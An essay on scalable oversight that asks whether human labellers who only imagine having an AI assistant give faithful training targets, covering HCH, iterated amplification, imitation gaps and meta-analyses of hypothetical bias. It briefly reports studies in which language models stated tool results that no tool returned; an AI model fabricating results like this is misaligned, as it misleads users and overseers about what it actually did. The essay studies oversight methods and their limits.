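# Can people demonstrate what they would do with tools they only imagine having?

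## Which oversight schemes depend on imagined help

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. People then supply examples and judgments that steer it towards the replies its developers want. This human work is called oversight. As models take on tasks that a person can't easily check, researchers have proposed giving the overseer a model as an assistant. The system in training then learns from what the person and the assistant produce together. This approach is known as scalable oversight or amplified oversight, and Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who worked on it at Google DeepMind, use the two names interchangeably.

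Some of these proposals aim at the answer a person *would* give with a capable model's help, or after very long thought. A developer who has the model can give it to the person and record what happens, but without the model someone has to guess. Whether such guesses match what people do once they have the tool matters a great deal to some schemes and hardly at all to others.

### From a person's answer to a training target

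A demonstration is an answer, or a series of steps, that a person produces for a model to imitate. In the simplest case, a developer pays someone to write a good reply to a request, and a training program adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. The reply is then a training target, which is an output that the program trains the model to reproduce or scores the model against.

Demonstrations are somewhat costly to collect and don't show which of two replies is better, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to make very capable AI safe. So developers also show people several outputs and ask which they prefer. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the main model trains to score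 well on its predictions. People now judge answers instead of writing them, but they face the same problem of guessing.

Judging work is usually easier than producing it, up to a point. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. A second model that searches for flaws can show a lawyer a few suspect lines to judge quickly.

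Lack of expertise is only one source of rater error. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways people put systematic error into a training signal. Averaging over many raters tends to cancel random errors but not consistent ones, so the model learns the consistent ones. It is far from obvious that an assistant fixes this, since a rater may simply defer to a persuasive explanation.

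### Hugh and the machine that imitates him

The purest form of the conditional is in *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a republished version of a short post from January 2016. Paul Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore also has a machine, which imitates a Hugh who has a machine, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", but granted that it had plenty of problems.

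Readers of the post asked how a tower of Hughs could answer anything. It never produces an answer if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, but it can if each Hugh answers what he can, splits the rest into smaller questions for the Hughs below, and uses their answers. For example, a Hugh who can't prove a theorem might ask the Hughs below him to prove three lemmas, and each of them either proves his lemma or splits it again.

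One reader wondered what a finite tree of people could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. If every question is used, the tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of one person's life. Christiano guessed that it could go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the set-up were slightly strengthened, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus. The disagreement remains unresolved because nobody is going to run a tree that large with real people.

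Another objection, which bears more directly on imagined help, is that the definition of HCH may not pick out a single set of answers. Suppose some "universal answer" would persuade any Hugh who read it to repeat it. A machine that always returned that answer would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is a class of solutions when the chain of questions need not end, and that ruling out the bad ones takes separate work. So a person told to answer as she would with HCH's help faces a worse problem than lacking the tool, because there may be no fact about what it would have told her.

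Christiano described variants of HCH that developers could build, but never proposed building HCH itself. The simplest variant is HCHᴾ, where P is some prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is quite different from P's prediction of HCH, because the human in HCHᴾ consults an actual, flawed system, and someone can record what he says. Predicting HCH would mean predicting the output of an endless tree that no one has observed. Of the two, Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but be much easier to implement.

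### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a training procedure that works in the same spirit. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the two of them working together. A round starts with a question Q and runs like this:

1. H reads Q and writes a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help.
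2. The current X answers it with A₁. H reads A₁ and writes another subquestion, and the exchange repeats a fixed number of times, k.
3. H writes a final answer, A, and the program stores the whole transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
4. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning both the subquestions and the final answer.
5. H′ takes H's seat, works through many fresh questions with X, and produces pairs of questions and answers.
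6. X trains on those pairs to give the answer A directly when it sees Q.

In practice, all of this runs in parallel. As X improves, it becomes a better helper, which improves the answers it learns from next.

H never has to imagine a better assistant than the one he has. At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers what he can alone. The first useful targets are therefore unaided human answers. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, gives an example of the later rounds. A human personal assistant sends one copy of the model to find a time for the client's meetings, another to choose lunch and another to balance the budget, and then combines the results. The human stays the same throughout and has access to whatever version of the model exists at the time, as one reader of the post explained to others who thought a machine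 replaced the human overseer after the first round.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduces the idea to one operation: a human answers a question with access to a model, and developers train the model to imitate the answer. In this account, HCH is the limit that the process would reach only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

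The procedure does contain a guess. Most of the training targets come from H′, which predicts how H would respond to X's answers. Because X keeps changing, researchers have to keep collecting new decisions from H and retraining H′ on them. Each new transcript shows what H did with the real X, so in that respect the guess is grounded in H's actual behavior. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question up, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

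But the experiments used a hand-written algorithm, not a human H, to split up five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, which is good evidence that the training loop is stable. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

### Judges with unlimited time

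Other schemes leave out the assistant and idealise the person instead. An approval-directed agent, a design from 2014, estimates the rating its overseer (Hugh again) would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent predicts the result of this long thinking without Hugh having to do it.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe a more extreme target for AI systems, the answer a person would give if she had access to all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as she liked, and had someone point out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy.

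Hugh's deliberation and reflective equilibrium are both forms of idealised judgement, meaning what a person would say with more knowledge, time or help than anyone has. Hugh's deliberation is much closer to what a real person could do. To rate an action well enough to guide the agent, Hugh needs to know only what the agent knows. If one of two boxes holds a diamond and the agent has some evidence about which, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it on that evidence. Someone with all the world's knowledge would name the box that has the diamond in it. Hugh's deliberation might take a few hours at a desk, and real AI assistants could supply much of what he needs, so a developer could run it for some actions and train on the result, which nobody can do with reflective equilibrium.

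It is also unclear whether the more extreme target exists. Very long reflection might change what a person cares about, and it's hard to say in what sense the final answer would still be hers. Irving and Askell raise a related worry from psychology. They quote the economist Robert Sugden against the idea that a human is a rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell, with true preferences that could be found by removing the errors. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for humans, and they spend most of their paper on debate instead, a method in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. This worry is serious for anyone who wants to collect demonstrations of idealised judgement, because a guess can't be accurate about an answer that doesn't exist. It is much less serious for a rating that Hugh would reach by the end of the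 afternoon.

In Google DeepMind's definition of amplified oversight, Shah and colleagues want human feedback on a superhuman AI's output to be as good as a person could give if she understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". The condition about reasons is close to the diamond case, since it concerns what the AI knows. The condition about reflection is as generous as Irving and Askell's. The definition covers one input and one output at a time, so it is less ambitious than informed oversight, the principle from which Shah and colleagues derive it. Under informed oversight, the overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorses them.

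All this is a standard for the quality of feedback, not an instruction to the overseer to pretend. In the methods Shah and colleagues go on to describe, a real model assists a real person, for instance by criticising another model's work. How close real assistance comes to the standard is an open question. They mention that an AI may act on patterns in a large dataset that have no short description in words, an obstacle no assistant can easily remove.

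### Who does the imagining

Some oversight schemes reduce how often a human has to help. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for the human part of the time, for example when it is confident. *human in the counterfactual loop*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a system that consults a person in a tiny random share of cases and always acts on its prediction of that person's feedback. The post also mentions a bolder variant with no consultation, in which the system predicts what a person would say if someone had trained him to oversee it. Nobody ever trains him, and only the system does any imagining.

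| How the person gets the help | Examples | What someone still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Used in every case | Amplifyᴴ(X) with H present for each question; raters who read a model's critique | Nothing about the help |
| Used in a sample of cases | Amplification with the predictor H′, as in Christiano and colleagues; Hubinger's part-time human | The person's response in the other cases |
| Played by another person | The debate experiments that Irving and Askell propose, with people as the debaters | Whether models would behave like the stand-ins |
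| Imagined | The prediction about Bob in *human in the counterfactual loop*; a person who writes demonstrations as if she had a model | The help, or the response to it, or both |
| Idealised | HCH; approval-directed agents; reflective equilibrium; the standard in Google DeepMind's definition | The response under conditions that may never hold |

In the top two rows, the person has real access, meaning she has the model and uses it while answering. With imagined access, she lacks the model, and someone asks her to answer as if she had it. None of the schemes above calls for a human demonstrator to imagine having access, but people use imagined access as a stopgap.

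The most obvious case for relying on imagined help is when the model that would provide it doesn't exist yet. A developer might want to prepare data this year for a system it will finish next year, and want that data to reflect what people will do with the finished system. Iterated amplification avoids the need to imagine help by starting from unaided answers, but its early targets are then no better than an unaided person can manage.

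A developer may also ask labellers to imagine a model's help because the model is slow or expensive to run for every labeller, or open to only a few staff. The developer could instead pay for real access on at least some of the questions. *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, the launch announcement of a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind, notes that most research on scalable oversight substitutes language models for human judges, partly because that makes experiments cheaper and faster. As a result, only a small part of the literature on oversight shows what people do when they have help.

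When the target is idealised, such as what a labeller would say in reflective equilibrium, no budget is large enough to reach it. The labeller will never be in that state, so what she writes down is a guess that neither she nor the developer can check later.

### When a guess counts as faithful

The assisted answer a(h, q, M) is the answer person h gives to question q with real access to model M. The guess g(h, q, M) is what she writes when she only imagines having M. A guess used as a training target is a faithful target if it matches the assisted answer she would have given.

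"Matches" should not require g and a to be identical, because a person who answers the same question twice with the same tool may write different answers. A fair test would compare the difference between g and a with the difference between two of her own assisted answers.

A faithful target can also be wrong. A lawyer with a flaw-finding model might accept a false alarm because the explanation sounded convincing. If she tends to accept the model's output more often than its accuracy warrants, a faithful target reproduces her overreliance. A developer who only wants good contracts might do better with an unfaithful target. Fidelity matters for schemes whose case for safety rests on the assisted person's judgement, because that case doesn't apply to a model trained on something else.

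No known experiment has compared a model trained on demonstrations from people who imagined having a tool with one trained on demonstrations from people who had it. The evidence on imagined help is indirect, and much of it comes from economists, who have long worried about the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose.

A hypothetical choice is a stated choice that has no effect on what the chooser gets or pays. A consequential choice is one that the chooser knows will or may be carried out. Suppose a woman asks ten neighbours in January whether they would help her carry furniture if she were moving house that Saturday. She isn't moving, so saying yes commits them to nothing. In May she has hired a van, asks the same question about the coming Saturday, and will count on whoever agrees. Nine say yes in January and five in May. One neighbour who changes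 his answer proves little, since he may have hurt his back in April. But if the same gap appears across many people and many favours, it is hypothetical bias, the systematic difference between hypothetical choices and matching consequential ones. The choices have to match because if the January question had been about a few boxes and the May question about a piano, the gap wouldn't show the effect of real stakes.

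A labeller who imagines having access to a model is in something like the neighbours' position in January. Unlike theirs, her answer may have real effects, because it is used in training. But she has less to go on than the neighbours, who know what carrying a sofa is like, because she doesn't know what the model would have told her.

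## Theory: what a person must guess when the tool is missing

Suppose a labeller has to write a good reply to the question "Can I drink grapefruit juice while I'm taking simvastatin?" Simvastatin is a drug that lowers cholesterol, and she isn't a pharmacist. With real access to a model, she goes through four steps:

1. She decides whether to consult the model or answer from what she knows.
2. She words a query, such as "Does grapefruit affect simvastatin?"
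3. She receives the reply, which is that the juice slows the breakdown of the drug, so patients should avoid it.
4. She checks the reply, perhaps against the leaflet in the box, and uses it to write her answer.

Let q be the question, r the model's reply and y her answer. Let g now stand for her whole way of turning a question and a reply into an answer, including what she already knows and how carefully she checks. Then y = g(q, r), where r is empty if she doesn't consult the model. When she only imagines having access, she gets no reply and has to make one up, r̂ ("r-hat"), so her imagined answer is g(q, r̂).

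A labeller can misjudge whether she would consult the model. If she has never heard of a problem with grapefruit, she would probably answer without consulting it, but when told to imagine having a model, she imagines using it. She can also misjudge the reply, because she would have worded the query differently with the model in front of her or because she doesn't know what it would return. Finally, she can misjudge how she would use the reply. She might picture herself checking the leaflet when, on a busy afternoon, she would have pasted the reply straight in. Strictly, the g she imagines in that case differs from her real one.

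How often a person consults the tool and how carefully she checks are her own habits, and she could get better at predicting them. The tool's reply is much harder to guess.

### The missing reply

Imagining the model gives the labeller no new information. To write g(q, r), she needs r. If she can work out that grapefruit slows the breakdown of the drug, she already has what the model would have given her and doesn't need it for this question. If she can't, her guess r̂ contains only what she already knew, and an answer based on it is her unaided answer reworded.

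The same argument has been made about chess. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, generalises this to say that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent one's exact moves, at least without machine aid. A reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand on paper. That would take an absurdly long time, but the objection shows that the argument is partly about time. The labeller could produce some replies herself with another hour, such as a list of the typos in a letter. Imagined access can work for those, but she has to spend the hour the tool would have saved.

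A person can be sure that a chess program will win without knowing its next move. Similarly, the labeller may be confident that the model would answer the grapefruit question correctly and still have no idea what the answer is. Her confidence may even lead her to write down her own guess as confidently as she would the model's reply.

Suppose she has 100 questions, is right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time when she consults, and would consult on 50. With real access, she gets 30 of the 50 unaided questions and 45 of the other 50 right, for a total of 75. With imagined access, she gets 60 right, even if she predicts perfectly which 50 she would have consulted on, because she receives no replies.

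The calculation assumes she would do equally well alone on both halves, but people tend to ask for help with what they find hard. If she is right alone on 80% of the questions she would keep and 40% of those she would take to the model, her unaided score is still 60, but her score with real access is now 85. So the better she is at knowing when she needs help, the more her score falls when the help is imaginary.

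Accuracy also understates how many answers change. In the even split, if being right with the model is independent of being right alone, consulting it turns 18 of her wrong answers into right ones and 3 of her right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 15, but at least 21 answers change, and a faithful target would have to reproduce all 21.

Her score with imagined access could differ from 60. Asking herself what a careful assistant would point out may make her think harder and raise her score, while trusting a bad r̂ would lower it.

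A person who has read about a model but never used it relies on documentation alone. Software simulations give a rough picture of how r̂ goes wrong in that case. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use personal apps, compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office app Lark against 50 recorded interactions with the real tools. Simulators that relied only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes and formats. Adding data on how the tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real responses.

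Language models also make up tool replies. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs, all classed as semantically wrong, in which commercial models never got a tool to run. In 462 of them, the model had written its request to the tool and its final answer in one go, so the answer stated a predicted result. Across 13 models, the rate of such fabrication ranged from 0% to 42.5% and depended heavily on the test software. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how any model behaves in general, but the runs are good examples of g(q, r̂) because their fluent answers report results that no tool returned.

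There is some evidence on the other side. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) found in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* that language models could simulate a tool's feedback realistically enough to train agents without the tool. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated searches. A simulator with 7 billion parameters did about as well as real search, and one with 14 billion could do better. I don't think this counts against the argument, because a language model already holds much of what a search would return, so it can supply a reply that the labeller can't.

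*Democratizing Tool Learning* also points out that a reply sometimes doesn't need to be true. When an agent is learning to look up the weather, a made-up "light rain, 52 °F" for Seattle does little harm if the agent learns to pick the right tool, pass it the right city and date, and read what comes back.

### Plans instead of answers

The best objection to the missing-reply argument is that the labeller may know what she would ask the model, even though she can't supply its reply. She could demonstrate the query and leave a real model to supply the reply later.

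Developers already separate a model's choices from the tools' replies when they train models to use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends training on the model's reasoning, tool requests and final answer, and masking out whatever the tools returned. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that training on retrieved text would teach a model to generate search results, when the aim is to teach it when and how to search. A demonstration of a query therefore doesn't need a made-up reply, because the training program would ignore it.

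But the program also trains on the final answer, which depends on r. A plan includes deciding to consult and wording the query, but not checking or using the reply. In the example, the labeller could mark her 50 questions now and write a query for each. Once the model exists, it can answer them, and the score reaches 75 if someone uses the replies as well as she would have. If she uses them herself, she has real access to the model, spread over two sittings.

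A person can also decide in advance how to use the replies. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split hard questions among many workers, considers a version of this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where a worker writes a simple program to combine the replies she will get. This suits a task like "ask for the price at three shops and return the lowest". It fails when she has to read a reply before she knows what to do next, and Ought prefers to pass the task to a new worker who can see the replies. Ought also notes that an action someone chose without looking at a piece of content can be reused whatever that content turns out to be. A good test of a plan is therefore whether she would take the same next step whatever came back.

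Fixing queries in advance can greatly increase the number needed. Suppose someone is looking for a name in an alphabetical list of 1,024 by asking whether it comes before or after some other name. She needs only ten questions if each can depend on the earlier answers, but roughly a thousand if she must fix them all beforehand, as Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020) note for searches of this kind in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*. She could instead write a branch for every possible answer, but ten rounds of yes or no would require 1,023 queries, and a chat model's replies vary much more than yes or no. Such planning is contingent reasoning, which people often do badly in laboratory experiments.

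Basing each question on earlier replies matters less if she may ask anything. If the names are numbered in binary, ten fixed questions ("Is the third digit a 1?") identify any of the 1,024, so adapting brings no advantage. A chat model accepts free-form queries, and the labeller could include her follow-up in the first query: "Does grapefruit affect simvastatin, and if so, which similar drugs does it leave alone?" Lecomte and colleagues add that adapting can help again when the answers contain errors whose frequency depends on the question, as a chat model's answers generally do.

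How people word even a single query depends on having seen replies. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,893 people who each had at least ten tries at reproducing a picture with an image generator, without knowing which generator they had. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. Nearly all the rest came from how people wrote prompts when they could see DALL-E 3's output. Those prompts were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive tries. Having GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts automatically removed 58% of DALL-E 3's benefit.

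The experiment dates from December 2023, and the total difference between the generators was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Still, the DALL-E 2 group could practise on a real generator, which a labeller cannot do when she imagines a model she has never used.

Some automated systems do use plans without replies. In *Search-E1* (2026), a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen an outline of the searches from another attempt, but not the evidence they found or the final answer. The model ran those searches, however, so later queries could build on earlier results. In *Gecko* (2026), by contrast, an agent refines its plan on simulated replies, and then an agent with the real tools uses the plan as a guide and can respond to the real replies.

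So a plan can replace an answer if the labeller knows the model well enough to word her queries and would ask the same questions whatever it returned. Even then, a real model must supply the replies before anyone writes the final answer.

### What a learner picks up from a teacher with different tools

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of methods for training machines on demonstrations, gives the example of a person who steers a robot arm around an obstacle that the robot's sensors can't detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when the obstacle is gone. The general problem is that a learner copies its teacher's actions without having the information the teacher based them on.

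In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) work out what such a learner ends up doing. One of their examples has four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and is worth 1 point. The other three need no code, but one earns 2 points and the other two each lose 2 points, and the good door changes every time. A teacher who knows which door is good walks straight to it. A learner who can't see what the teacher knows copies this by picking one of the three at random, and loses two thirds of a point on average. The learner would do better to learn the code and earn 1 point, but the teacher never demonstrates it.

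Their general result is that the best copy averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the learner:

π(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

Here S is the full situation, f(S) is the part the learner can see, and o is what the learner sees on this occasion. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap. There is no gap if the teacher's extra information does not change what the teacher does, a condition that *RAIL* (2026) also states.

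The labeller may instead have real access to the tool while the learner has to answer alone. Her answers depend on the reply r, but the learner sees only q, so it learns an average over the replies she might have received. Iterated amplification partly avoids this problem because the helper's answers come from the current version of the learner, so they contain nothing the learner couldn't in principle work out. The learner still lacks the time to do so, and training has to make up for that.

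Imagined access creates the opposite mismatch when the learner will have the model but the labeller didn't. Her answers depend on q and her own knowledge, not on any real reply, so by the same averaging result the best copy of her ignores r. A learner trained this way could ignore even an excellent tool. It may also never learn to look things up, because nobody demonstrates the search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this point about experts who already have the information, and it also applies to a labeller who jumps from the question to "the model confirms that…".

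Recent work on language models has tested what happens when the teacher has more information than the student. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as both. The student is given a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is also given a worked solution, and predicts each next word in the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off the student's failed attempts partway through and had both versions finish them. With a small model (1.7 billion parameters), the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%.

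The teacher's advantage is therefore largest where the student can't copy it. Hossain and colleagues prove that the training loss can't fall below the amount of information the hidden solution gives about the teacher's next word beyond what the student can already see. In their experiments, the standard method improved the smallest model by about 3 points but the largest, at 8 billion parameters, by only 0.14. Training mostly on attempts that had reached the right answer improved models of every size by 3.2 to 3.8 points.

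Other papers have found that the extra information does not reliably help. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used a teacher that had the solution to choose between ways of continuing a flawed attempt. The smallest model's success rate rose from 57% to 63%, but two larger models showed no reliable gain. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes a case where such information made reasoning models worse by up to 17% in relative terms. All of this work concerns models teaching copies of themselves, so it applies to human labellers only by analogy.

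Even a faithful target may do harm, because an assisted answer may contain facts that the learner doesn't have. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), training on such answers rewards a model for producing something that looks valid when it is unsure. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that the harm comes from forgetting, as the new facts interfere with ones the model already had. Imagined access may be safer in this respect, since an unaided labeller mostly writes things that a large model has already learned.

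On the other hand, a labeller who pretends to have consulted a good model will probably leave out her doubts. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained two models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written without any expressions of uncertainty. The models' scores on a mathematics competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the falls are two problems and four, but they are striking because the training solutions were all correct.

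A learner that can't match its teacher may also copy the wrong part of the teacher's behaviour. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot that can stack only slowly can reproduce the failures almost perfectly but not the successes, so by several natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

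A learner can still beat the labeller's 60%. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways an imitator can outdo the people it copies, the simplest of which is averaging out their noise. If three labellers are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. But labellers who all lack the same reply will tend to make the same mistake, which averaging doesn't remove. A learner that beats 60% in some other way may still not give the answers the assisted labeller would have given.

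### Losses over several rounds

In iterated amplification, the model from one round helps the person in the next, so a loss in one round can carry over to later ones. Suppose a model can do 100 things only because the people who wrote its training targets had help. If each round preserves 90% of them, 59 remain after five rounds. At 95% a round, 77 would remain, and at 80%, only 33.

Imagining a few consultations is enough to lose 10% of the benefit of consulting. In the example, consulting gave the labeller 15 extra right answers. If she has real access for 45 of her 50 consultations and imagines the other five, she averages 73.5 right answers and keeps 13.5 of the extra 15, or 90% of the benefit. If she imagines all 50, she has no benefit to pass on.

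The 59% figure depends on the strong assumptions that every round keeps the same share, builds only on what the previous round passed on, and recovers nothing already lost. If each round instead added a separate benefit of the same size, and the 10% loss applied only to that round's benefit, 90% of the total would remain. The procedure of Christiano and colleagues also calls for fresh answers from people with real access to the current model, which could restore some of what earlier rounds lost.

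Losses could also grow faster than the simple calculation implies. Ought warns that the more calls a system makes to its workers, the more likely it is that one fails, and an uncaught wrong answer can spoil every answer that depends on it. With 100 independent calls that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all succeed is 37%. Long tasks have a similar problem within a single round. *RAIL* gives an upper limit on how much a learner can lose by copying its teacher imperfectly. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps that matter, so a learner could lose up to a hundred times as much on a task ten times as long.

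No known experiment has measured such losses over several rounds with human labellers, and the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues involved no humans. The 90% figure is an illustration, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

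## Meta-analyses: what people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists have long studied a simpler version of the labeller's problem, which is whether people can say what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, traces the subject to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife. A clean coastline has no market price, so researchers ask people what one is worth to them. The economist Peter Bohm had already published the first well-known comparison of stated and actual payments in 1972, and researchers have since made hundreds more.

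### How the comparison works

In the basic experiment, a researcher splits people at random into two groups and shows both the same coffee mug. People in one group state their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to get the mug, and go home. People in the other group answer the same question knowing that they may have to buy it. The measure of hypothetical bias is a ratio:

R = average stated amount ÷ average amount when payment is real

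If the first group averages $9 and the second $6, R is 1.5, so people overstate by 50%. A ratio of 1 means there is no gap on average.

The second group needs a reason to answer honestly. One common method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, asks each person to write down a maximum and then draws a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least that price must buy the mug at that price, and the others can't buy it. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to a woman. If she writes $9 and the price is $8, she has to pay $2 more than the mug is worth to her. If she writes $4 and the price is $5, she misses a mug she would have been glad to buy. Her best answer is therefore $6. Another method, the Vickrey auction, gives people the same reason to be honest by making the highest bidder pay only the second-highest bid.

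Some researchers put both questions to the same people instead of using two groups. A meta-analysis then pools the ratios from many experiments.

### What the pooled experiments found

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and paid amounts. They kept 28, which gave 83 ratios of stated to paid amounts. Many of the other studies had used different methods to elicit the two amounts, which could by itself produce a gap between them.

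The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. Half of the ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.50, while the largest was 25.08. The ten largest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues looked for something the very large ratios had in common but found nothing.

Later meta-analyses include more studies. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, pooled 131 studies, and Hu told Crane in summary that people said they would spend about twice what they spent. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 ratios of stated to actual payments from 87 studies, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. The economists Foster and Burrows found a median overstatement of 39% across 77 studies, according to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*.

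*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) reports the highest average ratio of stated to actual amounts. Across 159 comparisons from 50 papers, stated amounts were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. When the researchers statistically pooled the comparisons of average amounts, the ratio was 1.79. They were writing for health economists, but only 36 of the 159 comparisons concern health, and most of those are about preventive products such as treated mosquito nets.

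Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked only at private goods and services, such as food, watches and music subscriptions. They pooled 115 ratios from 77 studies and reported that people overstate what they would pay by 21% on average. That would make the overstatement unusually small for consumer goods.

The 21% seems to come from confusing natural logs with base-10 logs. Schmidt and Bijmolt say they took the natural log of each ratio, but the values they print are base-10 logs. In one study, for example, people stated $109 on average and paid $12, a ratio of 9.08. The natural log of 9.08 is 2.21 and the base-10 log is 0.958, and the paper gives 0.9582. The average log in the paper is 0.1889. Treated as a natural log, it converts to a ratio of 1.21, the reported 21%. Treated as a base-10 log, it converts to 1.54. The appendix to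 *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* lists the average stated and paid amounts for every comparison, and the median of those ratios is 1.50. The average overstatement for consumer goods was therefore about 54%, which looks similar to the overstatement for everything else.

The table gives the corrected figures for Schmidt and Bijmolt. A pooled average here is one the researchers calculated from logs or odds, giving more weight to more precise studies.

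| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 ratios | 2.60 | 1.35 | – |
| Foster and Burrows | 77 studies | – | 1.39 | – |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | about 2 | – | – |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | 3.2 | – | 1.79 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 ratios | 2.11 | 1.41 | – |
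| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 ratios | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.54 |

*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examines how reliable the answers to a single yes-or-no payment question are, not whether people go on to pay.

### Why the headline figures differ

The meta-analyses disagree much less in their medians, which range from 1.35 to 1.50, than in their means, which range from 1.7 to 3.2.

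Five made-up ratios show why: 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9. Their mean and median are both 1.4. If the last experiment had gone badly wrong and given 10.9 instead of 1.9, the median would still be 1.4, but the mean would more than double, to 3.2.

Averaging the logs of the ratios gives a figure in between, which is 1.9 in the example with the outlier. Logs are useful because a plain average of ratios leans upwards even when there is no bias. If people state double what they pay in one experiment and half in another, the two errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. Averaging their logs and converting back to a ratio gives 1.

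The median is the better guess about a typical new experiment, but it doesn't show how large the ratio can get. In the collection of Atozou and colleagues, one ratio in ten was above about 3.7 for private goods and above about 4 for public goods (things like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others). Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which experiments will have ratios that high, so a researcher who divides every stated amount by 1.4 will usually be roughly right but occasionally very wrong.

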